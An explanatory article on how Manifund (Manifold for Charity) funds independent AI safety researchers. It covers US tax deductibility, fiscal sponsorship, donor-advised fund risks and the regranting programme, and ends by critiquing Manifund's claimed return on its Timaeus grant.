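# Tax-deductible funding of independent AI safety researchers through Manifund

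## Why gifts to researchers are not usually deductible, and what Manifund is

Manifund, legally named Manifold for Charity, is a small charity in San Francisco that collects donations and makes grants to individuals and small projects. Many of the people it funds work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and some of them work outside any university or company. Its main practical attraction for American donors is that giving to a charity can lower their tax bill, while giving directly to a researcher cannot.

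"Gifts to individuals are not deductible," according to *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*, from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). This rule applies regardless of the merit of the research. Giving the money to a charity and naming a researcher as the recipient does not help either, since the IRS's *Publication 526, Charitable Contributions* (2025) requires that a gift go to a qualified organisation and not be "set aside for use by a specific person". In 2023 Joseph Bloom, an independent AI safety researcher, raised $25,000 from a single donor through Manifund's site. A US taxpayer who had sent Bloom the same sum by bank transfer could not have deducted any of it.

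Many wealthier donors face a second obstacle because they have already put their charitable money into a donor-advised fund (DAF), which is an account at a charity. The donor takes the deduction when paying in and later recommends grants from the balance. The gift is irrevocable and the charity legally controls the money, though in practice it nearly always follows the donor's advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026). Americans held about 1.8 million DAFs in 2023, containing $283 billion. Most DAFs pay only established charities, so a donor who wants to fund a researcher from one usually needs a charity to act as an intermediary.

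### Charities and fiscal sponsors

501(c)(3) organisations are named after the section of the tax code that exempts religious, charitable, scientific and educational organisations from income tax. Each is either a public charity or a private foundation. A public charity draws its support from a broad public, while a private foundation typically has one donor or a small group behind it and must follow stricter rules, such as paying out 5% of its assets each year. The IRS presumes that an organisation is a private foundation until it passes tests of public support and control. Donors can deduct cash gifts to a public charity up to 60% of their adjusted gross income (roughly, income before the main deductions), compared with 30% for most private foundations.

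A researcher could found a new charity and apply for this status, but that is a lot of administrative work for one person with a six-month project. The usual alternative is a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations for a project that lacks charitable status. Lawyers classify these arrangements by letter, and two types are common.

Under Model A, the project becomes a programme of the sponsoring charity, which runs it, employs its staff, owns its assets and is liable for its debts. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* gives the example of a community garden that becomes the "Urban Agriculture Program" of a larger foundation, whose board can then change the garden's direction. Under Model C, the project stays separate and manages its own work and legal affairs. The sponsor accepts donations, grants money to the project under a written agreement,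 and remains responsible for making sure the money serves a charitable purpose. *Fiscal Sponsorships* puts typical fees at 10–15% of revenue for Model A and 4–9% for Model C.

Manifund resembles a Model C sponsor in that it approves and pays grants but does not employ the researchers or direct their daily work. Unlike Manifund, a conventional sponsor takes on a modest number of projects and keeps them for years. Educopia, which sponsors library and publishing projects, asks for at least $150,000 in annual revenue and charges 10% for Model C, according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship* terms. Manifund lets anyone post a proposal, and announced in 2023 that it expected to do best with requests of between $1,000 and $200,000. The donor's deduction depends on the charity's real power to refuse or redirect a grant, so it is legally wrong to call Manifund a pass-through, as people often do for convenience.

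### What the deduction is worth in 2026

A deduction reduces a person's taxable income, so its value depends on their tax rate. Someone who pays 24% on their last dollar of income saves 24 cents for each dollar deducted. Most people take the standard deduction, a flat amount that for 2026 is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple filing jointly, instead of itemising, which means listing charitable gifts, mortgage interest, state taxes and certain other expenses one by one. Itemising saves money only if the total exceeds the flat amount. About 9% of filers itemised in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026). Among those with incomes of $5 million or more, 83% did.

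Congress changed the rules for both groups in July 2025, in a law often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The changes to individual giving took effect in 2026.

Donors who itemise can now deduct only the part of their gifts for the year that exceeds 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with an income of $100,000, who loses the deduction on the first $500. The 60% ceiling on cash gifts to public charities, which had been temporary, became permanent.

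Donors in the highest tax bracket also face a cap. They pay 37% on their top slice of income, which in 2026 begins at $640,600 of taxable income for a single person and $768,700 for a joint return, but a deduction now saves them only 35 cents on the dollar. Congress did this by cutting their itemised deductions by 2/37, since 37% of the remaining 35/37 is 35% of the original amount. A couple with $1 million of taxable income and $100,000 of itemised deductions loses $5,405 of the deductions and pays $2,000 more in tax. The cut applies after the 0.5% floor, so both reduce a rich donor's deduction.

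From 2026 the law also lets a person who does not itemise deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 on a joint return, and the floor does not apply. A donor cannot carry an unused part of the deduction into a later year. The deduction also excludes gifts to donor-advised funds, as the law firm Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA* and Hunter College's donor guidance both explain.

That exclusion may apply to Manifund's own donors. Manifund is a public charity, and a plain gift towards its running costs should qualify. But many donors instead pay into a balance on the site and later recommend grants from it, which is very close to how a donor-advised fund works. Manifund reported having such funds or similar accounts on its 2024 Form 990, the public return that charities file annually with the IRS (reproduced on the data site Siviq). A small donor who takes the standard deduction should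 therefore ask before counting on the $1,000 deduction for money paid into a Manifund account.

The table uses the example of a $10,000 cash gift from a single person. It assumes that the donor makes no other gifts that year and, if they itemise, that their other deductible expenses already exceed the standard deduction.

| Donor and recipient | Amount deductible | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| Any donor, paying a researcher directly | $0 | $0 |
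| Income $90,000, standard deduction, 22% bracket, to a public charity (not a donor-advised fund) | $1,000 | $220 |
| Income $150,000, itemises, 24% bracket, to a public charity | $9,250 | $2,220 |
| Income $1 million, itemises, 37% bracket, to a public charity | $5,000 | $1,750 |

In the last line, the donor's income is $1 million, so the floor is $5,000 and half the gift is not deductible. Such a donor saves more tax by giving a large sum in one year than by spreading it over several. On a gift of $100,000, the same person would deduct $95,000 and save $33,250, compared with $37,000 before 2026.

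Shares and other assets that have risen in value get better tax treatment than cash. A donor who has held them long-term can generally deduct their full market value without paying tax on the gain, up to 30% of adjusted gross income for gifts to a public charity. This matters in AI safety, which has many donors from technology and cryptocurrency. Manifund's 2024 tax return included two non-cash gifts totaling $314,736, which it valued at cryptocurrency exchange rates. To deduct any gift of $250 or more, the donor needs a written acknowledgment from the charity.

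### How Manifund began

Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a company co-founded by Austin Chen. The company runs a prediction market, a website where people trade on the outcome of future events. In 2022 Manifold set up a separate non-profit for its charity programme, and some of the early money came from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and the connection later led to a lawsuit by its bankruptcy estate.

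The funding site came a few months later. Around February 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked Manifold to build a site for a small grants round. He wanted to test impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project. Investors buy the shares to pay for the work in advance. If a funder later judges that the project did good, the funder buys the shares, and the investors may profit. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* offered up to $20,000 for forecasting projects. It gave an example in which judges valued three projects at $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000, and the funder split the full $20,000 among them in proportion, paying $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. Chen hired a developer, and the two had a first version of the site running in two weeks.

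Manifund started with impact certificates, but they have not become its main business. In its review of 2023, Manifund judged that the mechanism worked but had not yet found much demand, because each round needed founders, investors and a funder willing to pay for work already done, and the funder was the hardest to find. Certificates accounted for only $45,000 of the $2.06 million that the site sent to projects that year.

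Most of the rest followed regranting, a model that the Future Fund had pioneered. A donor delegates a budget to a chosen expert, who recommends the grants. Chen knew the method because an offer from one of the Future Fund's regrantors had prompted Manifold's first investment round. In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor who admired the Future Fund's programme and wanted to pay for something similar. Manifund already had the site, the charity and the payment process in place. It launched its programme with about $2 million, whereas the Future Fund had distributed roughly $100 million in six months.

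### Who runs it, and how large it is

Chen is chief executive. The staff page also lists Caroline Ellison as a senior researcher in operations, not as head of a programme or the board.

 Ellison's full title there is "Senior Researcher & Ops". The 2024 return named three directors with votes: Chen, Vishal Maini and Ross Rheingans-Yoo.

On the same return, Manifund described itself as a 501(c)(3) organisation formed in 2022. According to the IRS's master record, reproduced in the 501c3lookup directory's entry *Manifold for Charity*, the agency issued its ruling in October 2022, the organisation is a publicly supported charity under section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code, and contributions to it are deductible. Donors can check its current status by searching for its tax number, 88-3668801, in the IRS's online search tool.

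By late November 2026, Manifund counted 520 funded projects, which had received $18 million, an average of about $35,000 each. Of that total, $5.64 million, a little under a third, went through regrantors. Manifund now runs three programmes, which are regranting, the impact markets that grew out of Alexander's experiment, and open fundraising, in which anyone can post a proposal and any donor can support it.

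Manifund gives less of its money to individuals than its reputation might suggest. Of the $3.12 million in grants it reported for 2024, $1.13 million went to individuals in the United States, $1.58 million to American organisations and $416,000 abroad. MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, received the most of any organisation, about $280,000.

Manifund also funds work outside AI safety. In 2023, technical AI safety received $1.57 million, about three-quarters of that year's total, and smaller amounts went to AI governance, biosecurity, forecasting and general science. In 2024, Manifund granted $100,000 each to a group that promotes land-value taxation, a think tank on animal welfare technology and a campaign for a pandemic response team. It also runs ventures in San Francisco: Mox, a shared workspace; Surplus, an incubator for founders of public-interest software; and Frame,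 a fellowship for people who make videos about AI.

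## How a donation reaches a researcher and why it can be deducted

Suppose a donor wants to support an AI safety researcher who has posted a proposal on Manifund with $10,000. The money reaches the researcher in six steps.

1. The donor pays $10,000 to Manifold for Charity. This payment is the charitable gift, so the donor deducts it for the year in which they make it, even if the researcher gets nothing until the following year. The donor sees a balance in their Manifund account, but the money now belongs to the charity.
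2. The donor offers the balance to the project. If the project never becomes active, the money stays in the account, according to the donation form on Austin Chen's page for *Mox*. In law the offer is only a suggestion to the charity.
3. The researcher signs a grant agreement.
4. Manifund reviews the project and writes down how the grant benefits the public. Manifold for Charity describes this as a check that the grant is legal, serves the public and fits its mission.
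5. Manifund sends the money by bank transfer. For grants that its regrantors recommend, Manifund (2025) says it can go from recommendation to payment in under a week.
6. The researcher reports on progress if Manifund asks.

### The grant agreement

Clause 1.5 of a Manifund *Grant Agreement* that awaited a recipient's signature in August 2026 contains the most important sentence for the donor's tax position: "The Charity has not yet decided to give this grant." At that point Manifund has only received a recommendation, and it can still refuse to pay after the recipient signs if the project does not fit its mission. The clause is missing from Manifund's completed *Grant Agreement* of March 2026 for another project, presumably because Manifund removes it after approving a grant.

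Most of the other terms concern Manifund's control over the money after payment. The recipient may spend the grant only on the named project, for purposes that the tax code recognises as charitable, scientific or educational, and needs Manifund's written agreement before changing the project substantially. The recipient must return any money left at the end. Manifund can also demand repayment if the recipient misuses the grant, supplies misleading information or stops work. If the only problem is slow progress, Manifund can recover only the unspent balance.

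Recipients must report every six months and at the end of the grant, but only if Manifund asks them to. They must work out and pay their own taxes, and Manifund will not increase a grant to cover them. They must also make their research results public and give Manifund a permanent, free licence to publish them. The licence is non-exclusive, so researchers can publish elsewhere. Making the results public helps Manifund show that it funded research in the public interest rather than a private favour.

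### Discretion and control

The donor can deduct the $10,000 only if Manifund does more than forward it. In a comment to the IRS, the law firm Adler & Colvin (2024) called fiscal sponsorship "decidedly not a conduit arrangement" because the sponsor keeps complete discretion and control over the funds.

The test goes back to *Rev. Rul. 62-113* (1962), a published IRS opinion on how the law applies to a set of facts. A parent had given money to a church fund that reimbursed missionaries, including the parent's son, for their expenses. The IRS ruled that the parent could deduct the gifts unless they were earmarked for the son. The deduction depends on whether the charity has "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use". Earmarking need not be in writing. In a later letter, the IRS cited two 1964 court decisions to explain that a mere understanding between donor and church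 that the money will go to one person also rules out the deduction.

A charity may nevertheless raise money for a particular project. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966) allowed donors to deduct gifts to an American charity that supported research by a foreign organisation and by people connected with it. The charity's board reviewed and approved each project before asking donors to fund it. The board could withdraw its approval at any time and spend the money on something else, and the charity refused gifts that had to go to the foreign organisation.

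On Manifund, by contrast, a project can attract donors before Manifund has approved it. Manifund can argue that the donor has already given the money to the charity and that the later choice of a project is not binding. This argument is stronger for a donor who pays into an account and then looks for projects than for one who pays in $10,000 on the understanding that a particular friend will receive it.

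A recipient doesn't need charitable status to receive a grant from a charity. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956) allows charities to make grants to individuals as long as they record each recipient's name and address, the amount, the purpose, how they chose the person and whether that person has ties to the charity's insiders or major donors. *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) has a similar rule for grants to organisations without charitable status.

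None of these rulings sets a minimum number of refusals. *Donor Control*, a 1999 IRS training text by Shoemaker, Kawecki and colleagues, discusses two court cases that give some idea of where the line falls. In National Foundation v. United States (1987), the court rejected the IRS's argument that a charity distributing donors' money was a mere conduit. The charity's donors had given without restriction. In 1997, another court ruled against the Fund for Anonymous Gifts, whose trustee had to follow enforceable conditions that donors attached to their gifts. The fund's appeal was still pending when *Donor Control* was written.

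Manifund looks more like the first organisation, since its donors have no enforceable right to a grant. But Shoemaker and colleagues recommended also testing such charities against a list of factors in a Treasury regulation. A charity does better on this test if its staff investigate independently, or if it states in its appeals for money that donors' advice does not bind it. It does worse if it leads donors to expect that it will follow their advice, or if it follows that advice "substantially all of the time".

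Measured against this list, Manifund's position is mixed. It reviews grants itself and reserves the right to refuse them, but two of its statements don't fit well with clause 1.5. Manifund's *Ways to give* tells donors that after adding money to an account they "can distribute it" among projects and regrantors. In 2026 Manifund also invited people who want to "make the decisions" themselves to become self-funded regrantors.

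A charity that almost always agrees with its donors can still pass the test. Sponsors of donor-advised funds nearly always follow their donors' advice, and those donors still get deductions. Applicants can also revise a proposal to fit the rules before Manifund has to refuse it. If Manifund seldom refuses a grant, its case probably depends on whether it really considers each one and can prove that it did.

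In early, undated internal notes from Manifold for Charity, the writer observes that Manifund's staff already asked themselves whether a project was charitable before approving it, but adds that this "needs to be documented." The writer suggests leaving a comment with every approval to explain why the project passed. The writer also describes the accounting as loose and questions whether Manifund was ready to handle grants for another funder, whose main reason for using it would be legal compliance.

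The agreements now contain a line for the public benefit, which answers part of this concern. In Manifund's March 2026 agreement to fund Seer, a software library to help AI agents study the inner workings of AI models, the entry is "AI safety (technical/scientific research)". The attached project description is one sentence long, with nothing under the questions about goals, spending and track record. Manifund may have known much more about the project, but an outsider could not tell from the form why Manifund funded it. Poor records can have serious consequences. In *Determination Letter 201749012* (2017), the IRS revoked the status of a charity that could not show how it had selected, approved and monitored its grants.

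### Donor-advised funds

Section 4966 of the tax code puts a 20% tax on any distribution from a donor-advised fund (DAF) to an individual. The charity that holds the fund pays the tax, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the distribution owes a further 5%, up to $10,000, as the Treasury and IRS explain in the Federal Register (2023). Distributions from a DAF to a public charity are exempt, so a donor can recommend a grant from a DAF to Manifund, and Manifund can later make grants to individuals out of its own money.

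This becomes less certain when the same donor also chooses the researcher. In November 2023 the Treasury and IRS proposed regulations with an example in which a DAF pays "Charity X", and the donor or the DAF's sponsor has arranged for Charity X to pay an individual whom the donor recommends. The agencies would treat the two payments as one taxable distribution, and the tax on $10,000 would be $2,000. The example is relevant to Manifund because it has advertised its service to DAF holders who want to fund independent researchers. Manifund could reply that it makes its own decision about the second payment, so nobody has arranged it. The example doesn't specify how much independence would be enough.

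Manifund's own donor accounts may be DAFs too. The legal definition has three conditions: a charity owns and controls the account, the account is identified with particular donors' contributions, and a donor has, or reasonably expects to have, advisory privileges over it because they donated. On a plain reading, a Manifund account meets all three. Under the proposed regulations in the Federal Register, an account would meet the second condition if the charity kept a formal record of each donor's contributions, even if it mixed the money with its other funds. Permission to make non-binding recommendations would satisfy the third.

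If the accounts are DAFs, a grant of $9,500 from one of them to an individual could cost Manifund $1,900 in tax. Manifund's discretion and control over the money would not prevent this, because a charity owns and controls every DAF by definition. The law excludes from that definition some funds that make grants to individuals for travel, study and similar purposes, but the charity must appoint the selection committee, donors must not control it, and the board must approve an objective procedure in advance. A single donor picking a project from a website does not clearly meet these conditions.

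Donors to Manifund risk earmarking if they insist that their gift go to a particular person, and the account looks more like a DAF if they give first and advise later. A gift to a programme that the charity has already approved is safer on both counts, since under the proposal, directing a gift to one of the charity's own programmes does not by itself give the donor an advisory privilege.

Lawyers for other fiscal sponsors are also concerned. Adler & Colvin's *Proposed Regulations on Donor Advised Funds* (2024) warned that many more sponsored projects could become DAFs if the government adopts the text as written. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship & Proposed DAF Regs?* noted that even a project's director might count as a donor's adviser. The government kept the rules on its 2025–26 work plan when it dropped other DAF items, according to EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority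 Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025). The rules were still not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*.

It is unclear whether Manifund's accounts are donor-advised funds (DAFs). Its 2024 tax return does not resolve this, because the question Manifund answered there covers both DAFs and similar accounts. On its giving page, Manifund tells American donors that they can deduct their gifts, but it does not discuss section 4966. It may have a legal answer that it has not published.

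### When the deduction is worth more than the fee

A donor with an income of $200,000 who itemises, has a marginal tax rate of 24% and makes no other gifts that year can deduct $9,000 of a $10,000 gift. The first $1,000 is not deductible under the 2026 floor of 0.5% of income. The deduction saves $2,160 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $7,840.

Manifund then takes a fee for its operations, which it describes as 5% of donations. It says it prefers this to separate fundraising because donors' willingness to pay shows whether the service is worth its cost. It does not specify whether it takes the fee when the donation arrives or when it pays the grant, but either way, a single $10,000 donation to one project leaves the researcher with $9,500, less any bank and currency charges.

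For the same cost of $7,840, the donor could have sent the researcher $7,840 directly. Which is better depends on the researcher's taxes. If the direct payment is an untaxed gift and the Manifund grant is taxable income at a rate *t*, the researcher ends up with the same amount when

9,500 × (1 − *t*) = 7,840,

which gives a rate of about 17.5%. Above that, the direct gift leaves the researcher with more. If both payments are taxable, Manifund delivers about 21% more at any tax rate.

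| Donor's situation and recipient's tax | Researcher keeps, paid directly | Researcher keeps, through Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| Itemises; direct gift untaxed, grant taxed at 12% | $7,840 | $8,360 |
| Itemises; direct gift untaxed, grant taxed at 25% | $7,840 | $7,125 |
| Itemises; both taxed at 25% | $5,880 | $7,125 |
| Does not itemise; neither taxed | $9,760 | $9,500 |

The last line is for a single donor in the 24% bracket who takes the standard deduction. Their deduction saves at most $240, which is less than half of the $500 fee. It saves nothing if the Manifund account is a DAF.

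In Commissioner v. Duberstein (1960), the US Supreme Court held that a gift must come from "detached and disinterested generosity", so calling a payment to a researcher a gift does not make it one. A donor who admires a researcher and sends money without conditions may meet that standard. But a donor who pays for an agreed piece of work is buying that work, and the payment is income to the researcher. For many donors who want to fund a specific project, the money is therefore taxable to the researcher whether they pay directly or through Manifund, and Manifund has the advantage.

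Researchers who live on such income often have a combined tax rate well above 17.5%, since self-employment tax is about 14% before any income tax. In a 2023 proposal to Manifund, the organiser Holly Elmore set aside about $10,000 of a $50,000 salary for self-employment tax.

### Foreign recipients and political work

Donors cannot normally deduct a gift to a foreign charity, but an American charity can make grants abroad if it approves the purpose and keeps control, as in the 1966 ruling. Manifund has to be able to show what happened to the money. Manifold for Charity concluded in its internal notes that foreign recipients needed to track their spending. In *Determination Letter 201511033* (2015), the IRS revoked the charitable status of an organization that supported a network of schools abroad because it lacked such evidence. The IRS also took the secondary position that the charity had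 been a conduit, so its donors' gifts were not deductible.

Political work faces stricter limits. A 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose candidates for public office, and Manifund's agreement extends this ban to recipients. Lobbying, or trying to influence specific legislation, is legal in limited amounts. Manifold for Charity says that almost all its recipients agree not to lobby, and that when rare exceptions do, it keeps its total lobbying spending within the limits of the "expenditure test". Under this test, a charity that spends $3 million a year on its charitable work may spend up to $300,000 on lobbying, and at most a quarter of that on urging the public to press legislators. The two agreements from 2026 contain no separate ban on lobbying, so Manifund may have changed its standard terms.

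These limits affected Elmore's proposal. In July 2023 she asked for $85,000 to spend six months organising a popular movement for a moratorium on the most advanced AI, including holding public demonstrations and building voter support for laws to slow AI development. In a comment on the page, Elmore (2023) worried that the proposal was out of scope for Manifund because it involved political advocacy. She edited it to include only activities that a 501(c)(3) charity can fund, but noted that some might still count towards Manifund's lobbying allowance.

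Chen wrote in Manifund's newsletter that the charity was still working out how much of the project it could pay for. Elmore opened a separate GoFundMe page for individual donors, who could not deduct their gifts, but the money was free of the restrictions on a charity's grants. Manifund later funded some of the work, and it lists a grant of about $5,300 to Elmore, recommended by Chen and another regrantor, Joel Becker. It later granted $100,000 to PauseAI US, Elmore's organisation, according to Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc*, which draws on the charity's tax filings.

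## How regranting works and what it has funded

In Manifund's regranting programme, donors let someone who knows the field choose which researchers to fund. A 2023 regrant started Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks change during training.

The programme's anonymous main donor had given $1.5 million and picked five regrantors. One was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, who wanted six months to find out whether the new approach was worth pursuing. Hubinger recommended $100,000 and explained why on the project's public page. Three more regrantors then added $43,200 between them, and Manifund checked the project and paid.

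The donor had no veto over this grant. Donors can choose which regrantors to fund, raise the budgets of those who do well or nominate new ones, but Manifund describes a gift to a regrantor's budget as "not withdrawable" in the donation form on its regrantor pages. A donor's main check is deciding afterwards whether to give again. According to Manifund, the anonymous donor reviewed the grants in September 2023 and found them somewhat better than expected.

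Manifund can veto grants. In an older version of its FAQ, it reserved the right to do so for any reason, but said that staff would "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". Deferring to regrantors is probably less of a problem for the tax deduction than deferring to the donor would be, at least when Manifund chose the regrantor itself.

### Budgets from 2023 to 2026

The programme began in 2023 with 14 regrantors. The anonymous donor's five regrantors could each recommend up to about $400,000. Manifund chose the other nine and gave them budgets of about $50,000 each, funded mostly from a general grant by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a large funder of AI safety. The regrantors were volunteers, unlike the Future Fund's, who were paid.

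The smaller budgets worked better in some ways. Manifund found that the regrantors with large budgets were busy, made fewer grants and talked less with the others. Hubinger, who made nine grants, was an exception. Much of their money was still unspent in December, when several of them sent in recommendations at once. The recommendations exceeded the remaining budget, so Manifund had to turn down two projects it would otherwise have approved.

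In 2025 Manifund gave each regrantor at least $100,000 and looked for people with more time, ideally five or more hours a month. It also asked them to favour small, urgent grants to people they knew but larger funders did not.

| Year | Regrantors | Starting budget each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 at launch | $50,000–$400,000 | About $2 million planned |
| 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2 million granted |
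| 2026, basic plan | 10–15 | $100,000 | $2 million sought |
| 2026, larger plan | 35 | $200,000 for 15 people, $50,000 for 20 | $5 million sought |

The starting budgets in the larger plan add up to $4 million. The rest would presumably go to regrantors who make exciting grants, since Manifund plans to top up their budgets.

It is unclear how much of this money Manifund has raised. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a follow-up to the 2026 appeal, lists more than 30 people Manifund would like to give $50,000 each "if we raise $2m". Many had agreed, but Manifund did not yet know whether others were interested. Manifund's dashboard lists a $10,000 grant from June 2026 under the 2025 programme, so at least one regrantor was apparently still spending the previous year's budget.

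In a post written after June 2026, Manifund put its regranting budget to date at $5.2 million. By late November, it counted $5.64 million in grants through regrantors. If the two figures measure the same thing, regrantors gave about $440,000 between the two dates.

### Self-funded regrantors

To become a self-funded regrantor in 2026, a person needs at least $50,000 to donate. Manifund particularly wants employees of AI companies, who often know which researchers are good and some of whom have recently turned shares into cash. It would like them to fund part of their own regranting budgets, an arrangement it first tried with a programme of very small grants run by Leo Gao.

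Like any donor with a Manifund account, self-funded regrantors can support individuals and leave the agreements and payments to Manifund. They also see proposals from outside their own circle and can discuss them with other regrantors. For tax purposes, though, they are donors advising on their own donations, so the unanswered question of whether Manifund's accounts are donor-advised funds matters most for them.

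Regrantors can also put money into companies. Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund arranged investments of $400,000 in Equistamp, which evaluates AI models, and $350,000 in Seldon, which supports AI security start-ups. Zhang also arranged a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch. If a loan is repaid or an investment pays off, Manifund's general policy is to return the proceeds to the regrantor's Manifund account. The regrantor can then recommend new grants with the money but cannot keep it, because it still belongs to the charity.

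Manifund thinks loans and investments make companies more careful with money than grants do, especially for sums of $100,000 or more. Loans and investments can also create conflicts of interest. In 2023 Manifund made two loans of $300,000 from its own funds. One went to Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that was temporarily short of cash, and the other to AltX, a trading firm run by Marcus Abramovitch, who was also a Manifund regrantor. Manifund reported a good return on both.

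### The grants Manifund is proudest of

Manifund opened its 2026 appeal with a list of early grants that it considers its best. The table gives its account of them.

| Recipient | Regrants | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | Grew, then merged into Resolution, which received $160 million |
| Rob Long, research on AI consciousness | $7,200, October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
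| Joseph Bloom, independent research | $25,000, July 2023 | Released a software library for studying AI models and now leads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | Built tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study their models |
| WMDP, a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge | $190,000, January 2024 | Became a standard test in research on removing such knowledge |
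| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000, 2023–24 | Grew from a part-time project to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour | $335,000, August–December 2023 | Grew from eight people to about forty |

Long's grant is the best example of regranting funding work that an ordinary application process might miss. Long had ideas for experiments on AI consciousness but wasn't sure whether to ask anyone for money and had not written a proposal, so a committee was unlikely to fund the work. The regrantor Joel Becker knew of Long's ideas and hesitation, and paid for five weeks of work so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch".

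Manifund admits that the case for Apollo is weaker because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere. Manifund also shares the credit for Bloom's work with a private donor, Dylan Mavrides, who gave another $25,000 through the site.

To choose these grants, Manifund asked Claude Cowork, an AI tool made by Anthropic, to rank all its regrants by how well they had turned out, and featured six of the top eight. It defends looking only at successes by arguing that giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few very good grants can make up for many failures. That is reasonable if the successes are large enough and would not have happened anyway. Manifund's argument that they are large enough relies heavily on Timaeus.

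### Did the Timaeus grant grow 53-fold?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as a start-up and the regrantors as its early investors. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million, an estimate it considers conservative.

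Timaeus raised $599,700 from all sources in 2023. $32 million is about 53 times that amount, so Manifund concludes that its $143,000 "would have grown" to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all regranting up to then.

The sum treats a grant as a valuation. When a start-up raises an amount *R* by selling a fraction *f* of its shares, the whole company is worth *R*/*f*. Charities have no shares, so Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same imaginary fraction every year. The fraction then cancels out:

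($32,000,000 / *f*) ÷ ($599,700 / *f*) ≈ 53.

But Manifund's comparison leaves out dilution, which reduces earlier investors' share of a start-up each time it issues new shares. Timaeus raised money in 2024 and 2025 before the merger in 2026, so by Manifund's assumptions the stake would have been diluted three times. If each round sold a fraction *f* of the company, the stake would be worth $7.6 million × (1 − *f*)³. At 20% per round, a plausible figure for a young company, it would be worth $3.9 million, less than the regranting budget. The comparison holds only if each round sold less than about 12%.

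The result also depends on how much of the $160 million one credits to Timaeus:

| Share credited to Timaeus | Growth | Value of the $143,000, no dilution | Value if each round sells 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% (Manifund's choice) | 53-fold | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

The main problem, which better numbers would not fix, is that funding is a cost. Unlike an investor in a successful start-up, Manifund has no stake in Resolution to sell, so no money will come back to pay for other grants. The $160 million is evidence that a large and experienced funder expects good work from Resolution, but the benefit to the world depends on what the researchers discover, and in 2026 it was too early to know.

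It is also uncertain how much the first grant changed. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, about three times what the regrantors gave. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, Richardson judged that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and credited the regrantors with starting the group several months sooner. Hoogland gives them more credit, and is "pretty sure" that their public support played a significant role in securing later grants. Even if the regrantors only started a good research group a few months early, that may well have been an excellent use of $143,000, but it is a much smaller claim than a 53-fold return.

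### Grants that fitted less well

Manifund has been unusually open about its doubts over some grants. Richardson, who had recently joined the staff, picked out three that seemed poor uses of regranting, even if the recipients were good.

The first was a $200,000 grant from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, for a new test of advanced models. The public proposal contained very little detail because the project was confidential, and Epoch already had large funders. Richardson also worried that AI companies could use such tests to make their models more capable. Aschenbrenner, quoted on Manifund's site, said he made the grant because better tests help people forecast when powerful AI will arrive, which helps policymakers.

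Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management. Richardson thought its leaders might be too inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Gleave stood by the grant because very few AI safety groups had gained any influence in European policy, and SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

The third and most awkward grant was $250,000 for AI Frontiers, a publication run by the Center for AI Safety. It was recommended by Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. Manifund allows regrantors to fund their own projects and promises to examine such grants more closely. Richardson objected that donors who admire Hendrycks's organisation can give to it directly, while those who pay for a regrantor's budget are hoping for that person's judgement of other people's work. Hendrycks disputed this, saying that AI Frontiers was only a few weeks old and that the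 earlier WMDP grant was a fairer example of this kind of grant.

Other regrantors have been stricter about conflicts of interest. In 2023 Becker had a conflict with a biosecurity project and passed the project to another regrantor, Gavriel Kleinwaks, who gave it $41,700.

These criticisms are more about fit than failure, and Manifund has published much less about projects that achieved little. Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research was one modest disappointment. Regrantors paid $9,000 towards it, but it received about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous edition, and Leech did not produce a planned version for policymakers. Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors who paid for it, was less convinced than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant. Manifund nevertheless presents the survey as a success story in its 2026 invitation to self-funded regrantors,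 and says that Coefficient Giving went on to "fund the rest". But according to Richardson's earlier account, that funder gave $5,000 and other donors gave $12,000.

### Who should be choosing?

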